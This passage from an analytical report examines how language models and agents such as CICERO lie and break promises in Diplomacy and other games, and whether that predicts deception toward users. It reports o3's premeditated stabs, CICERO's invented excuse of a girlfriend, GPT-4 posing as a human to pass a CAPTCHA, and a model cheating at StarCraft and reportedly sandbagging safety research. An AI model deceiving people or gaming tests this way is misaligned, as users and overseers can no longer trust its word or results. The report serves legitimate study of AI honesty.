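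o3's move in spring 1912 is the most elaborate of the broken promises. It told Italy and Russia that its army in Galicia would go back to Silesia. It proposed a permanent demilitarized zone that included Galicia and Budapest, and it asked the Italian units in Rumania and Serbia to hold their positions as proof of "the sincerity of your de-escalation talk". Both of those provinces border Budapest. The request therefore covered the two Italian units best placed to keep Germany out, and o3 then sent its army into Budapest.

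The request fits the attack, so the attack was probably premeditated. This doesn't prove it, because a player who really wanted a demilitarized zone would have asked for the same thing, and the report quotes no diaries. In autumn 1914, o3 attacked Warsaw with two units working together, which rules out a mistyped order. Autumn is also the season when captured centres change hands. It is again unknown whether o3 decided to attack before or after promising Russia that Silesia would hold.

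A strict count of the top ten moments gives o3 two clear broken promises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one and o4-mini one. This covers only one game, and nobody has checked the other 218 moments in this way. Still, the count shows that the total of 84 betrayals is too unreliable to quote, and that a Claude model was capable of deceiving a neighbour before anyone described Claude as the pacifist of the series.

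### From August 2025 to the leagues of 2026

In August 2025 Duffy published the next round of results in Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*. The main comparison covers 20 games in which various models played France against weaker opponents, some with an ordinary prompt and some with an aggressive one. o3 did best overall, and Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the ordinary prompt. GPT-5 went from what Duffy called a "patsy" to a formidable player with the aggressive prompt. The article reports how well the models did at winning but doesn't count their lies.

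It does report one result relevant to Claude Opus 4's reputation. As they gained supply centres, all the other models rated more of their rivals as enemies, while Claude Opus 4's ratings grew friendlier.

These ratings support the peaceful picture of Claude Opus 4 better than any of the anecdotes, because there are many of them and they compare the model with others on the same scale. But friendliness is different from honesty. A model can rate a neighbour as an enemy, say so and never lie to it, or rate it as a friend and still break a promise to gain a supply centre.

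Every then announced Battle of the Bots, a September 2025 contest with a $1,000 prize for the person whose prompt led an agent to victory. Every doesn't appear to have published figures on lying from the contest. A contest between prompts would be weak evidence of which model is more honest by default anyway, because entrants could ask for as much treachery as they liked.

CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a third-party listing of 15 models, includes scores for later models. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 60%. o3 and xAI's Grok-4-Fast have 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 has 57%, the same as the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash. First place is only seven points ahead of ninth. Llama 4 Maverick, which was surprisingly good at betrayal in June 2025, is third from last with 38%.

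The listing doesn't include an explanation of what the percentages measure or who ran the games, and it uses each model's best public result, which favours models with more attempts. It contains nothing on lies or broken promises. It does show a Claude model within a point of o3. Claude can no longer be described as the player that loses because it won't fight, and Claude Sonnet 4's results suggest that this description was already out of date by August 2025.

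Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a later league that was running in October 2026, addresses the problem of counting betrayals. It lets a power attach formal pledges to its messages, such as keeping the peace, staying out of a province or supporting another power. Software compares each pledge with the orders and marks a broken one on the map as a stab, so no judge model is needed to decide whether "Let's attack Ruhr together" was a promise. A power can still avoid being marked by lying in the ordinary text of a message and pledging nothing.

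In Cogplomacy, Claude plays all seven seats and the entrants differ only in their prompts, so the results don't compare different companies' models. After 475 rounds, ratings in the competition division ranged from 850 to 1,158, so the same model can evidently play much better or worse depending on its instructions. Its honesty probably varies with them too, but the standings don't show betrayals.

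### The chart of September 2026

In September 2026 an X user called sensho posted a chart comparing how recent models play Diplomacy. Claude models lied and betrayed more than any others. Better players tended to lie more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. One of those, GPT-6 Astra, was far ahead of all the other models without needing to lie.

The post is known only from an aggregator's copy. No known page gives the number of games, the prompts, the opponents or the definition of a lie, so readers can't check the result or estimate its margin of error. The missing definition matters most. A model that promised impossible support would be labeled a traitor under labels like those in the May 2025 game, and even a proposal that the other side refused might count as a broken promise under the looser standards of the harness study.

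The chart is a reason to run a documented comparison of Claude with other current models, but it is not enough evidence to conclude that Claude is the least honest of them.

### Why the two pictures of Claude differ

The contrast between the 2025 and 2026 results is smaller than it first appears. The honest Claude of 2025 was mostly Claude Opus 4, but Every described the Claude models in general as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack on Trieste doesn't fit that description, and evidence from outside Diplomacy doesn't fit it well either. King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, an account of simulated international crises, describes Claude as building trust while the stakes were low and later going further than it had said it would. So the Claude models may never have been honest as a family, even before the 2026 result.

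The way betrayal was measured probably explains some of the rest. Every judged whether Claude Opus 4 would betray someone to avoid losing. A chart of lies and betrayals presumably counts them, and counts depend on how long a model survives and how much it talks. In an invented example, one player goes out in 1904 after breaking two of its six promises, or 33%. Another lasts until 1915 and breaks 12 of 60, which is six times as many betrayals but only 20% of its promises. If newer Claude models survive longer than Claude Opus 4 did, they would look more treacherous on a raw count even if they had become more reliable.

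Different prompts alone could explain a reversal. GPT-5 went from weak to formidable when only the wording of its prompt changed, and the aggressive prompts came after the June matches. If sensho's games used similar prompts, a comparison with Every's first matches would test the prompts as much as the models.

The opponents have changed as well. Shi and colleagues, who used simple games that separated private plans from public announcements, concluded that the rate of planned deviation is "not a fixed model property". When one player is as far ahead as GPT-6 Astra reportedly was, the others may have to form and abandon alliances quickly to survive, so a model that would honour a stable alliance could break several. This is speculation, since the chart's line-ups are unknown.

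It is also quite possible that newer Claude models do deceive more in this game. Anthropic has trained several generations since Claude Opus 4, and a model that plans better will spot more chances to profit from a false promise. That would fit the chart, where skill and lying mostly rise together. But the May 2025 game shows that a Claude model can break its word without any change in training, so this explanation is less needed than it first seems.

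Explanations that appeal to a company's values are the weakest. Lacort and Alfaro, in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play a Strategy Game*, attributed Claude's pacifism to Anthropic's safety principles and o3's ruthlessness to the efficiency prized in Silicon Valley. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so Silicon Valley's values explain little of the difference between their models, and the appeal to Anthropic's principles would have to account for what happened at Trieste. Their warning against seeing betrayal or loyalty where there is only the effect of training is sounder.

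To compare the models fairly, researchers could give Claude Opus 4 and a current Claude model the same seat, prompt and six opponents. If both broke their promises equally often, the reversal would be due to differences in the prompts, the opponents or how broken promises were counted.

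## Does deceiving help an agent win, and what holds it back?

Breaking agreements helps a Diplomacy agent win when its partners keep trusting it, and hurts it when most of them retaliate. Researchers have shown this for agents that sign formal contracts. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with agents that negotiate in English, so the evidence that strong language models win by lying is still mostly correlational.

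### What a stab can win and what honesty can build

A stab can take a centre that an open attack can't. In the Belgium example, England can defend if it expects the French attack, so France gets Belgium only if England trusts France.

Honesty makes longer plans possible. Two neighbours who trust each other can send all their units elsewhere, for years if necessary, instead of keeping some at home to guard against a stab.

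Vice reports that honesty is more common and more useful among experts than among casual players. It says this is because casual players can't find the best moves or plan far ahead, so manipulation matters more to them, while strong players can make good use of a reliable ally. Andrew Goff, the champion who worked on CICERO, told Vice that he often admits to people that he is attacking them, which gives them a reason to believe him when he says he won't. He thinks the warning doesn't hurt him, because the victim can't tell whether it is a bluff.

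Goff is probably right that warnings build trust. The victim can compare a warning with the attacker's orders as soon as the turn ends, so a series of true warnings is evidence of the attacker's honesty. It is less clear that warnings do the attacker no harm. CICERO's designers built the value filter on the opposite assumption, that a warned victim will defend. And the more people trust a player, the more that player can gain from a single lie. Goff's argument explains why good players seldom lie, but it doesn't show that they never should.

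### Anonymity, short games and a single winner

The benefits of honesty come later, so honesty helps a player less when the players will have fewer dealings with each other in the future. In the anonymous league where CICERO played, a reputation lasted for only one game. Goff, a world champion, presumably keeps his reputation from one tournament to the next, which may be one reason honesty works so well for him.

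The league's games also ended after 1908 at the latest. On the final turn, a player has nothing to lose by breaking a promise. Everyone knows this, so promises should become less believable as the end approaches.

A player needs 18 of the 34 centres to win, so two allies can't both win. If they eliminated everyone else and held 17 each, the league's scoring would give them 50 points apiece if the game ended there, but either could get all 100 by taking one more centre. In Every's 2025 matches, which had no draws, stopping at 17 each would have given neither a win. Rules that reward shared draws make it easier to stay loyal.

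### Agents that sign contracts

To measure what agreements and betrayals are worth, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, replaced conversation with contracts. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, started with agents that played without messages. The agents had learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for doing well. The researchers let them sign contracts in pairs about the coming turn, and tested two types:

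- **Peace.** Neither side may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it.
- **Joint plan.** The contract lists every order that both sides will give. Each agent proposes one plan to each of the others and then chooses a single plan from those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one.

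An agent judges a peace contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. For joint plans, it looks for the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. A plan that raises each side's chance of winning by three percentage points scores 3 × 3 = 9. One that gives five points to one side and one to the other scores only 5, although the total gain is the same. This scoring favours balanced deals, which the other side is more likely to accept.

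At first the contracts were binding. Agents that could sign joint plans won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and agents that could sign peace contracts won up to 56% more often. Their advantage grew with the number of agents they could make deals with. All the agents chose moves with the same trained networks, so the contracts must have caused the difference.

### Agents that break contracts

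Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding and compared six types of agent:

| Agent | What it does with its own contracts | What it does when a partner breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps them | Nothing |
| Simple Deviator | Ignores them when choosing orders | Nothing |
| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partner will comply, and breaks them for any expected gain | Nothing |
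| Binary Negotiator | Keeps them | Refuses to deal with that partner for the rest of the game |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps them | Tries to lower that partner's chance of winning for the rest of the game |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps them until breaking them looks profitable and safe, then acts like a Conditional Deviator | Nothing |

Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. Even Simple Deviators, which did not try to exploit anyone, clearly beat Baseline Negotiators. A contract restricts which moves an honest partner can make, but an agent that ignores it can still choose any move.

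None of these agents practised premeditated deception. Deviators chose contracts exactly as Baseline Negotiators did, as if they were going to keep them, and decided only afterwards whether to break them. They resemble CICERO when it changes its plan after a sincere promise. An agent that proposed contracts *in order to* break them could look for deals that left its partner exposed, and might gain even more. The experiment measured the gain from breaking commitments made without that intent, so it may underestimate the gain from premeditated deception.

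### Why punishment changed the best choice

Refusing to deal with a deviator reduced its advantage, but deviators could still win more often than Binary Negotiators when there were few Binary Negotiators in a game. Sanctioning Agents were a stronger defence. When they outnumbered the Conditional Deviators, they won much more often than the deviators did.

After a partner *j* breaks a contract, a Sanctioning Agent *i* stops choosing the orders with the highest V_i, its own estimated chance of winning. It chooses the orders with the highest

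V_i − α · V_j

where α sets how much it cares about hurting the deviator. The researchers used α = 1. Suppose that England is a Sanctioning Agent, that France has broken a contract with it, and that England has two options (the numbers are invented):

- Attack Germany. England's chance of winning is 20% and France's is 25%, so the score is 20 − 25 = −5.
- Attack France. England's chance is 18% and France's is 15%, so the score is 18 − 15 = 3.

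Before the betrayal, England would have attacked Germany. Now it attacks France, which costs England two points and France ten.

Against Baseline Negotiators, an agent can break a contract every turn for any gain, however small, because its victims will sign another one. A Sanctioning Agent never deals with the deviator again, so the deviator can betray each partner only once per game and is punished on every remaining turn. It does best to wait until the gain is large and the punishment will be weak or short.

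The researchers built the Learned Deviator to find that moment. It breaks its contracts for the first time when two conditions hold. The immediate gain must be above one threshold, and the danger of retaliation must be below another. It measures the danger as

ψ = min(V_partner, 1 − V_own − V_partner)

where V_partner is the winning chance of its strongest contract partner. If France has a 45% chance of winning and England, its partner, has 10%, then ψ is 10%, because England is too weak to do much harm. If France has 35% and England has 60%, ψ is only 5%. England is strong, but it is so close to winning that it has every reason to attack France already, so France loses little by provoking it.

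The researchers tested several pairs of thresholds. For each pair, one Learned Deviator played six Sanctioning Agents in more than 40,000 games. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its joint plans. When it broke a peace contract, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. When it broke a joint plan, it did so on turn 93 on average, in games that averaged 110 turns. Human players often do the same, staying loyal until one decisive betrayal late in the game. Calhamer similarly advised players to stab only when it will overwhelm the victim.

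This patience gained the Learned Deviator very little. It won 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with joint plans. If every game had a winner, 1.7% would mean winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Even this gain may not be real, because with 40,000 games the margin of error on the 1.7% would be nearly three points either way, and picking the best of several settings tends to exaggerate an advantage.

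CICERO's threshold of about one point for a stab resembled the first of the Learned Deviator's two conditions. CICERO had only a weak version of the second, because it couldn't estimate how much losing other players' trust would hurt it.

Punishment is only a partial solution, because it also hurts the punisher. In the example, England gives up two points to hurt France, and the other five players share the benefit. A Sanctioning Agent that kept learning might therefore stop punishing, or start breaking contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was nearly, but not fully, stable. They suggest that playing repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate. Anonymous leagues prevent this kind of repeated play.

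### Competitions where nobody could cheat

Some competitions make every agreement binding. In the Diplomacy league of the 2017 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, entrants wrote only the negotiating part of their agents. Deals could commit a unit to a particular order or set up a demilitarized zone. A shared module called D-Brane chose every agent's orders and always obeyed the deals. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) explains that this gave agents no chance to cheat.

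Agent Madoff, Tan's entry, shows how much this simplifies negotiation. When another power asks it to support an attack on an occupied province, half of its decision depends on how badly it needs the unit elsewhere. The rest depends on the strength of the two powers involved and on how they have treated it. It doesn't have to estimate whether the other side will keep its part of the deal. Diplominator, an earlier program that Tan describes, did have to. It rated each player's trustworthiness by past behaviour and stopped helping anyone who didn't help it in return.

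A competition like this tests how well agents find good deals, but it can't test whether honesty is a good strategy, because every entrant is forced to be honest.

### Testing an offer before accepting it

Punishment comes after the victim has lost something. A player who recognised a false offer in time could avoid the loss, and the deceiver would gain nothing. The detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built in 2025 tries to recognise false offers using three measures: bait (what the offer promises the victim), switch (what the victim would lose) and edge (what the deceiver would gain).

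The detector doesn't need access to the sender's plans. Software first translates the message into orders. CICERO's policy then predicts what the recipient would have done without the offer, and CICERO's value function estimates how both players would do if the sender kept its word and if it didn't. A classifier combines the three results with the text of the message.

Suppose that France offers to support England from Belgium into Ruhr, and that the value function gives these estimates on the 100-point scale (again invented):

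| England's orders | France's orders | England's score | France's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Ruhr | Support the attack | 20 | not needed |
| Hold Belgium | Support the attack | 16 | not needed |
| Attack Ruhr | Take Belgium | 9 | 19 |
| Hold Belgium | Try to take Belgium | not needed | 15 |

- Bait = 20 − 16 = 4. England gains four points by accepting if the offer is honest.
- Switch = 20 − 9 = 11. England loses eleven points if it accepts and the offer is false.
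- Edge = 19 − 15 = 4. France gains four points because England believed it.

The offer is tempting and dangerous for England, and France would gain by breaking it, so a test based on these values should flag it. If France had no second army in Picardy, its lone attack on Belgium would fail whether England moved or held, and edge would fall to about zero. France could still be lying, but would have little reason to.

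In the paper's example, Austria asks Italy to use its army in Trieste to support Serbia, while planning to attack Trieste. Bait is 5.4 points, switch is 10.2 and edge is 1.1. Italy risks a lot, although Austria gains only slightly from Italy's mistake.

On 1,000 messages between people, 80 of them lies, the classifier raised far fewer false alarms than Llama 3.1, a general language model from Meta. The researchers tested Llama in two ways, and also give figures for the human players who had originally received such messages:

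| Detector | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies found |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with bait, switch and edge | 95% | 24% |
| Llama, asked whether the message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55% |
| Llama, comparing the message with orders CICERO predicts | 15% | 6.5% |
| Human players | 25% | 20% |

When asked directly, Llama flagged 45.5% of all messages and did little better than random flagging, which would have been right 8% of the time. But this version of Llama has only 8 billion parameters, so its failure is weak evidence of what current models could do. The classifier's 95% is also based on only 20 flags, 19 of which were correct. When the researchers replaced the part that reads the text with a stronger model, the classifier found 41% of the lies, but only 77% of its flags were correct.

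The classifier's one false alarm was Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian attack on Galicia if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. Bait, switch and edge measure the temptation to deceive, and a tempted player may still be sincere. In an early test that used thresholds for these three values and ignored the text, only 14% of the flagged messages were lies.

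Edge could also help show how much deception is worth, because it estimates what the deceiver gains when the victim believes the offer. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report its average over the lies that people told. That average would probably be higher than the long-term gain, because CICERO's value function doesn't account for lost trust.

### Does lying cause winning?

In the September 2026 chart of language models, better players tended to lie more. Lying may help them win, but strong players also survive longer and so have more chances to profit from a lie.

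The Learned Deviator shows how misleading this kind of correlation can be. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, nearly four times an equal share. But it broke contracts only when the gain was large and retaliation unlikely, so it was probably already well ahead in many of those games. Over all its games, its advantage was at most 1.7%. If it had broken a contract in 5% of them (an invented figure), that advantage would mean betrayal raised its chance of winning those games from about 49% to 53%.

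Experiments that change how much agents lie are better evidence of whether lying helps them win, and outside Diplomacy their results are mixed. In a bidding game in *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived by default, and telling them that deception was allowed made them do it more. GPT-5's deception-density score for its messages rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but win rates didn't improve. In a version with several turns, one group of strong models won 80% of the time when the prompt didn't mention deception and 66% when the prompt allowed it. However, these agents hadn't learned from earlier games, and *Evolving Deception* argues that deception does win once agents can adapt through experience.

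Agents that break their announcements about equally often can also earn quite different amounts. In Shi and colleagues' restaurant game, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements and earned an average of 2.99, while GPT agents broke 96.7% and earned 2.00. Every player in a group was a copy of the same model, so the difference came from what the agents did after the false announcement, when the Llama agents cooperated and the GPT agents didn't.

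There is less evidence on whether lying helped CICERO. Restricting its messages made no measurable difference in games against copies of itself, but no published experiment compares CICERO with a version that had to keep its promises.

The contract experiments by Kramár and colleagues remain the clearest causal evidence on whether breaking promises helps an agent win at Diplomacy, because the researchers chose which agents would break their word and kept the rest of their play the same. The Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as partners that ignored betrayal, but less often than partners that punished it when the punishing partners were in the majority. A model that wins more by breaking promises to trusting opponents could therefore win less by doing so against opponents that retaliate.

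## Does deception in Diplomacy predict deception elsewhere?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the models that lie most in Diplomacy also lie most as ordinary assistants. The closest evidence comes from other games, where one model kept about 90% of its announcements in one game and broke nearly all of them in another. A model's rate of lying in Diplomacy, high or low, is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat its users.

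### The case that it matters

CICERO can only play Diplomacy, so any wider lesson from it has to be about how people build AI systems. Park and colleagues argue that Meta tried to make CICERO honest but the system still learned to deceive, so other developers who try to build honest systems may fail too.

Park and colleagues describe other AI systems that deceived. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, learned to send troops towards an area it was not going to attack. Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed people into folding. Outside games, GPT-4 pretended to be a human with a vision disability and so got someone to solve a test meant to keep bots out. They worry that such abilities could lead to fraud, election tampering and systems that behave well only during safety tests. They want regulators to treat AI systems capable of deception as at least high risk.

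Meta's team mainly checked whether a message matched CICERO's plan at the time, so CICERO could drop the plan a minute later without telling anyone. The developers of a customer-service agent could make the same mistake by checking that the agent's promises match the company's records when it makes them, but not whether it tells customers when the records change.

The claim that CICERO *learned* to deceive is weaker, because its training never rewarded it for a successful lie. AlphaStar's feints and Pluribus's bluffs are better examples of learned deception, but people don't expect poker players to be honest about their cards.

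### The case that it doesn't

People who play Diplomacy agree to a game in which others may lie to them about their moves. Many betray a friend in the game and are honest with that friend afterwards. A language model in the 2025 harness is also told to control 18 supply centres and is not asked to be honest. If it lies to get them, it is arguably following its prompt.

This is a strong objection to treating a stab as a sign that a model is generally dishonest. It is a weaker defence of CICERO, because Meta set a stricter standard than the rules do and publicly said CICERO largely met it.

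The objection also assumes that a model will stop lying when it no longer has permission. That isn't certain, since the agents in *Evolving Deception* deceived even when the prompt gave them no permission.

A model that breaks a promise in Diplomacy might treat any goal as permission to lie, or it might lie only because it recognises a game in which everyone expects lies. A company could tell a sales agent to maximise its sales and not mention honesty. The first kind of model would lie in that job too, but the second might not.

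Every presented its matches as a way to find out whether models designed as faithful assistants would "remain true to their word, even as they compete". The matches can help answer that question, but they can't show how the same models behave when they aren't competing.

### An excuse that wasn't about the board

CICERO's claim that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend is a useful test of both arguments because the claim was about who was playing rather than about the game.

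The rules of Diplomacy don't excuse CICERO for explaining an absence with an invented girlfriend, though a human player who did the same would probably be within the spirit of the game. The people in Meta's league had agreed to let other players lie to them, but they had no reason to think that one of those players was a program, and they hadn't agreed to negotiate with software that claimed to have a human life. The instruction to win doesn't explain the message either, since nobody has shown that CICERO chose the excuse because it would help.

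The message also only partly supports Park and colleagues. CICERO was probably just imitating people, and Park and colleagues' definition of deception covers false beliefs caused by imitation, but it also requires a regular pattern, and this was one message.

Even so, this kind of deception may be more likely than a stab to occur outside Diplomacy, because it didn't require a rival, a plan or rules that allow lying. A chatbot trained on human conversations could give the same excuse to a customer who asked why it was slow to reply.

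Park and colleagues propose "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to clearly distinguish AI systems and their output from people and their work. Disclosing that a model is an AI wouldn't stop it from claiming to have a girlfriend, but few people would believe it. Disclosure also doesn't seem to weaken CICERO's play much, as it still won most of its games after Wongkamjan and colleagues told players about the bots.

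### The same models in six games

Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a model's deception carries over from one setting to another. They had the same three models play six games, and the agents stated a private plan before each announcement. The agents played in groups of five, some made up of copies of one model and others of a mix of models. Each group played 20 runs of ten rounds, which gave about 126,000 observations. After every round, the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated each other's trustworthiness for use in the next round.

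Every agent received the instruction to "maximize your outcome" and no guidance on whether it could lie. The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke when all five were copies of the same model.

| Game | What each player chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | A cheap or expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
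| Bar | To go or stay home, when going is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Lake | How many fish to catch, when everyone gets nothing if the total is too high | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer | Whether to give up a small reward so that nobody suffers a large loss | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Shared fund | How much to pay into a pot that grows by half and is split equally | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
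| Joint project | How much effort to make, when the reward depends on whoever does least | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

All three models varied enormously in how honest they were, but Shi and colleagues slightly exaggerate when they write in their abstract that the same model ranges from perfect honesty to near-total deviation. No model reached both extremes. Only Claude was perfectly honest in any game, and it never broke more than 61.9% of its announcements.

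The share of broken announcements that the agent had already planned to break also varied. For GPT-5.2, it was nearly 100% in the restaurant game and 4.5% in the volunteer game. The abstract reports at least 96% for both GPT-5.2 and Llama in the restaurant and bar games, but the paper's detailed results show only about 32% for GPT-5.2 in the bar game.

The models' rankings were somewhat consistent across the six games. Llama broke the most announcements in five of them, and Claude broke the fewest in four. So the choice of model matters, but a researcher who tested only the lake game would have judged Llama the most honest of the three. Three models are too few to show how well a ranking in one game predicts a ranking in another.

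A model can deceive often without exploiting anyone. In the bar game, the Llama agents nearly always said they would go and then stayed home, so they earned almost nothing.

The rates also changed as the agents gained experience. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game and 6% in the second. Its agents kept ordering the expensive dish but usually admitted it in advance. In the shared fund, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke at least 97% of their announcements in the first round and less than 10% in the last. The agents' partners discovered these lies immediately and then met the same agents again. A user who asks an assistant one question may never discover a lie, so the first-round rates could be a better guide to that situation than the average rates.

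Claude's deception rate also depended on the other players. In the joint project, Claude never deceived copies of itself, so a test using only copies would have found no deception. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, its deception rate was 60% if it announced first and 13% if it announced last.

All of these games had the same stages and nearly the same prompts. Moving from Diplomacy to helping a user changes much more, so there is little reason to expect a betrayal rate to stay the same. Training as assistants may make models behave more consistently with users than with rivals in a game, but this experiment didn't include any users.

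### Planned lies, unplanned lies and silence

One of the researchers, Shi (2026), tested models in two more settings for a master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception*. In the first part, Shi gave nine models an announcement they hadn't chosen and let each act once. The models broke 56.6% of these announcements. They did so in 72.9% of the cases where it helped them without hurting the group, and in 38.4% of the cases where it helped them at the group's expense.

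Another model then read the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. Most of the nine models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were going back on their word. GPT-5 mini's reasoning didn't mention the announcement at all in 83.3% of its cases. Such cases are hard to call premeditated deception, or even lying. Because Shi had assigned the announcements, the models may also have treated them as less binding than their own promises.

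In the other setting, agents gathered resources and could write anything to each other. When they planned to deceive, they mostly did it by withholding information, which a check of individual messages couldn't detect. CICERO's silence before an attack is similar, and the count of broken commitments also missed it. If planned deception carries over from Diplomacy to other work, it could therefore change form, from a false promise in the game to an omission in a report to a user.

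### A game where one side has to lie

Diplomacy players can choose to be honest, but in Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf or Mafia, deception is a large part of playing on the evil team. Evil players know who their teammates are, while good players don't know whom to trust. Everyone votes each day on a player to execute, and the evil team's leader, the Demon, secretly kills someone each night. The good team has to execute the Demon before too many of its players die.

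The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 running 386 games between language models for *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first. It was about 430 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on Elo, a rating scale from chess, so it would be expected to win about 92% of their games.

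In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good character who gets clues about who is evil. In a private message, an evil teammate suggested that the Demon accuse him, because he was "expendable". The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then used a power to confirm that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

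The accusation was true, but it made the Demon's false claim to be the Investigator believable. This is clearer evidence of premeditation than anything in the published Diplomacy games, because the teammate proposed the trick in private before the Demon carried it out. In another of Patel's games, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and schemed just as elaborately. One evil player would become the new Demon if the old one died, so she joined the vote to execute him. She also persuaded a good player to accept that he should be executed next if the game continued, even though his execution would win the game for the evil team.

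These games show that current models can plan a lie together and keep it consistent under questioning. The games don't measure how willing the models are to lie, because members of the evil team have to lie to play well. Patel's ranking also appears to combine results from both teams, so Astra's lead may come partly from its skill at catching liars.

Astra's result contrasts with the September 2026 chart, in which it was far ahead at Diplomacy without needing to lie. If the chart is right, Astra lies very well when its role requires it but seldom when the rules merely allow it. It would then be honest in Diplomacy because of the strategy it chose, not because it lacks the skill to lie.

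Evidence on how Astra behaves elsewhere is mixed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the company's most aligned model. In one test with difficult or impossible tasks, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured whether the models stayed within limits, not whether they told the truth.

Astra did break the rules in a StarCraft contest between programs, some written by AI models and others by people. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) relays a report that it cheated when it was struggling to keep up. According to Developpez.com's *GPT-6 Astra d'OpenAI, frustré de perdre à StarCraft, décide de tricher*, Astra's own program had lost to strong opponents, so Astra downloaded a copy of the best human-written one and had that compete instead.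 *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses reports of more serious misconduct. These accounts don't include a rate of deception that could be compared with the chart, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model that plays Diplomacy honestly will be honest elsewhere.

### The missing experiments

No published study appears to have tested the same models both in Diplomacy and in ordinary assistant tasks, or to have trained a model on Diplomacy and then tested whether it had become less honest elsewhere.

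Developers already test whether models are honest with users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on deception in coding and on how the model behaves with a broken search tool. Researchers could give tests like these to about 20 models and have the same models play Diplomacy, asking them for their planned orders before each message. They could then check whether the models that planned the most false promises also deceived users most often.

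The training experiment would need a comparison group. Researchers could train one copy of a model on full-press Diplomacy and another on the version without messages, then give both the same honesty tests before and after. If only the first became less honest, the cause would probably be the negotiating rather than the extra training or the habit of playing to win. Yan and colleagues have already trained a Qwen3 model on full-press Diplomacy, so that part of the experiment is possible.

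Models may lie in Diplomacy because the game permits it. To test this, researchers could replay the same positions with prompts that allow lying, don't mention it or forbid it. If a model planned as many false promises when the prompt forbade lying, the game's rules would not explain its deception.
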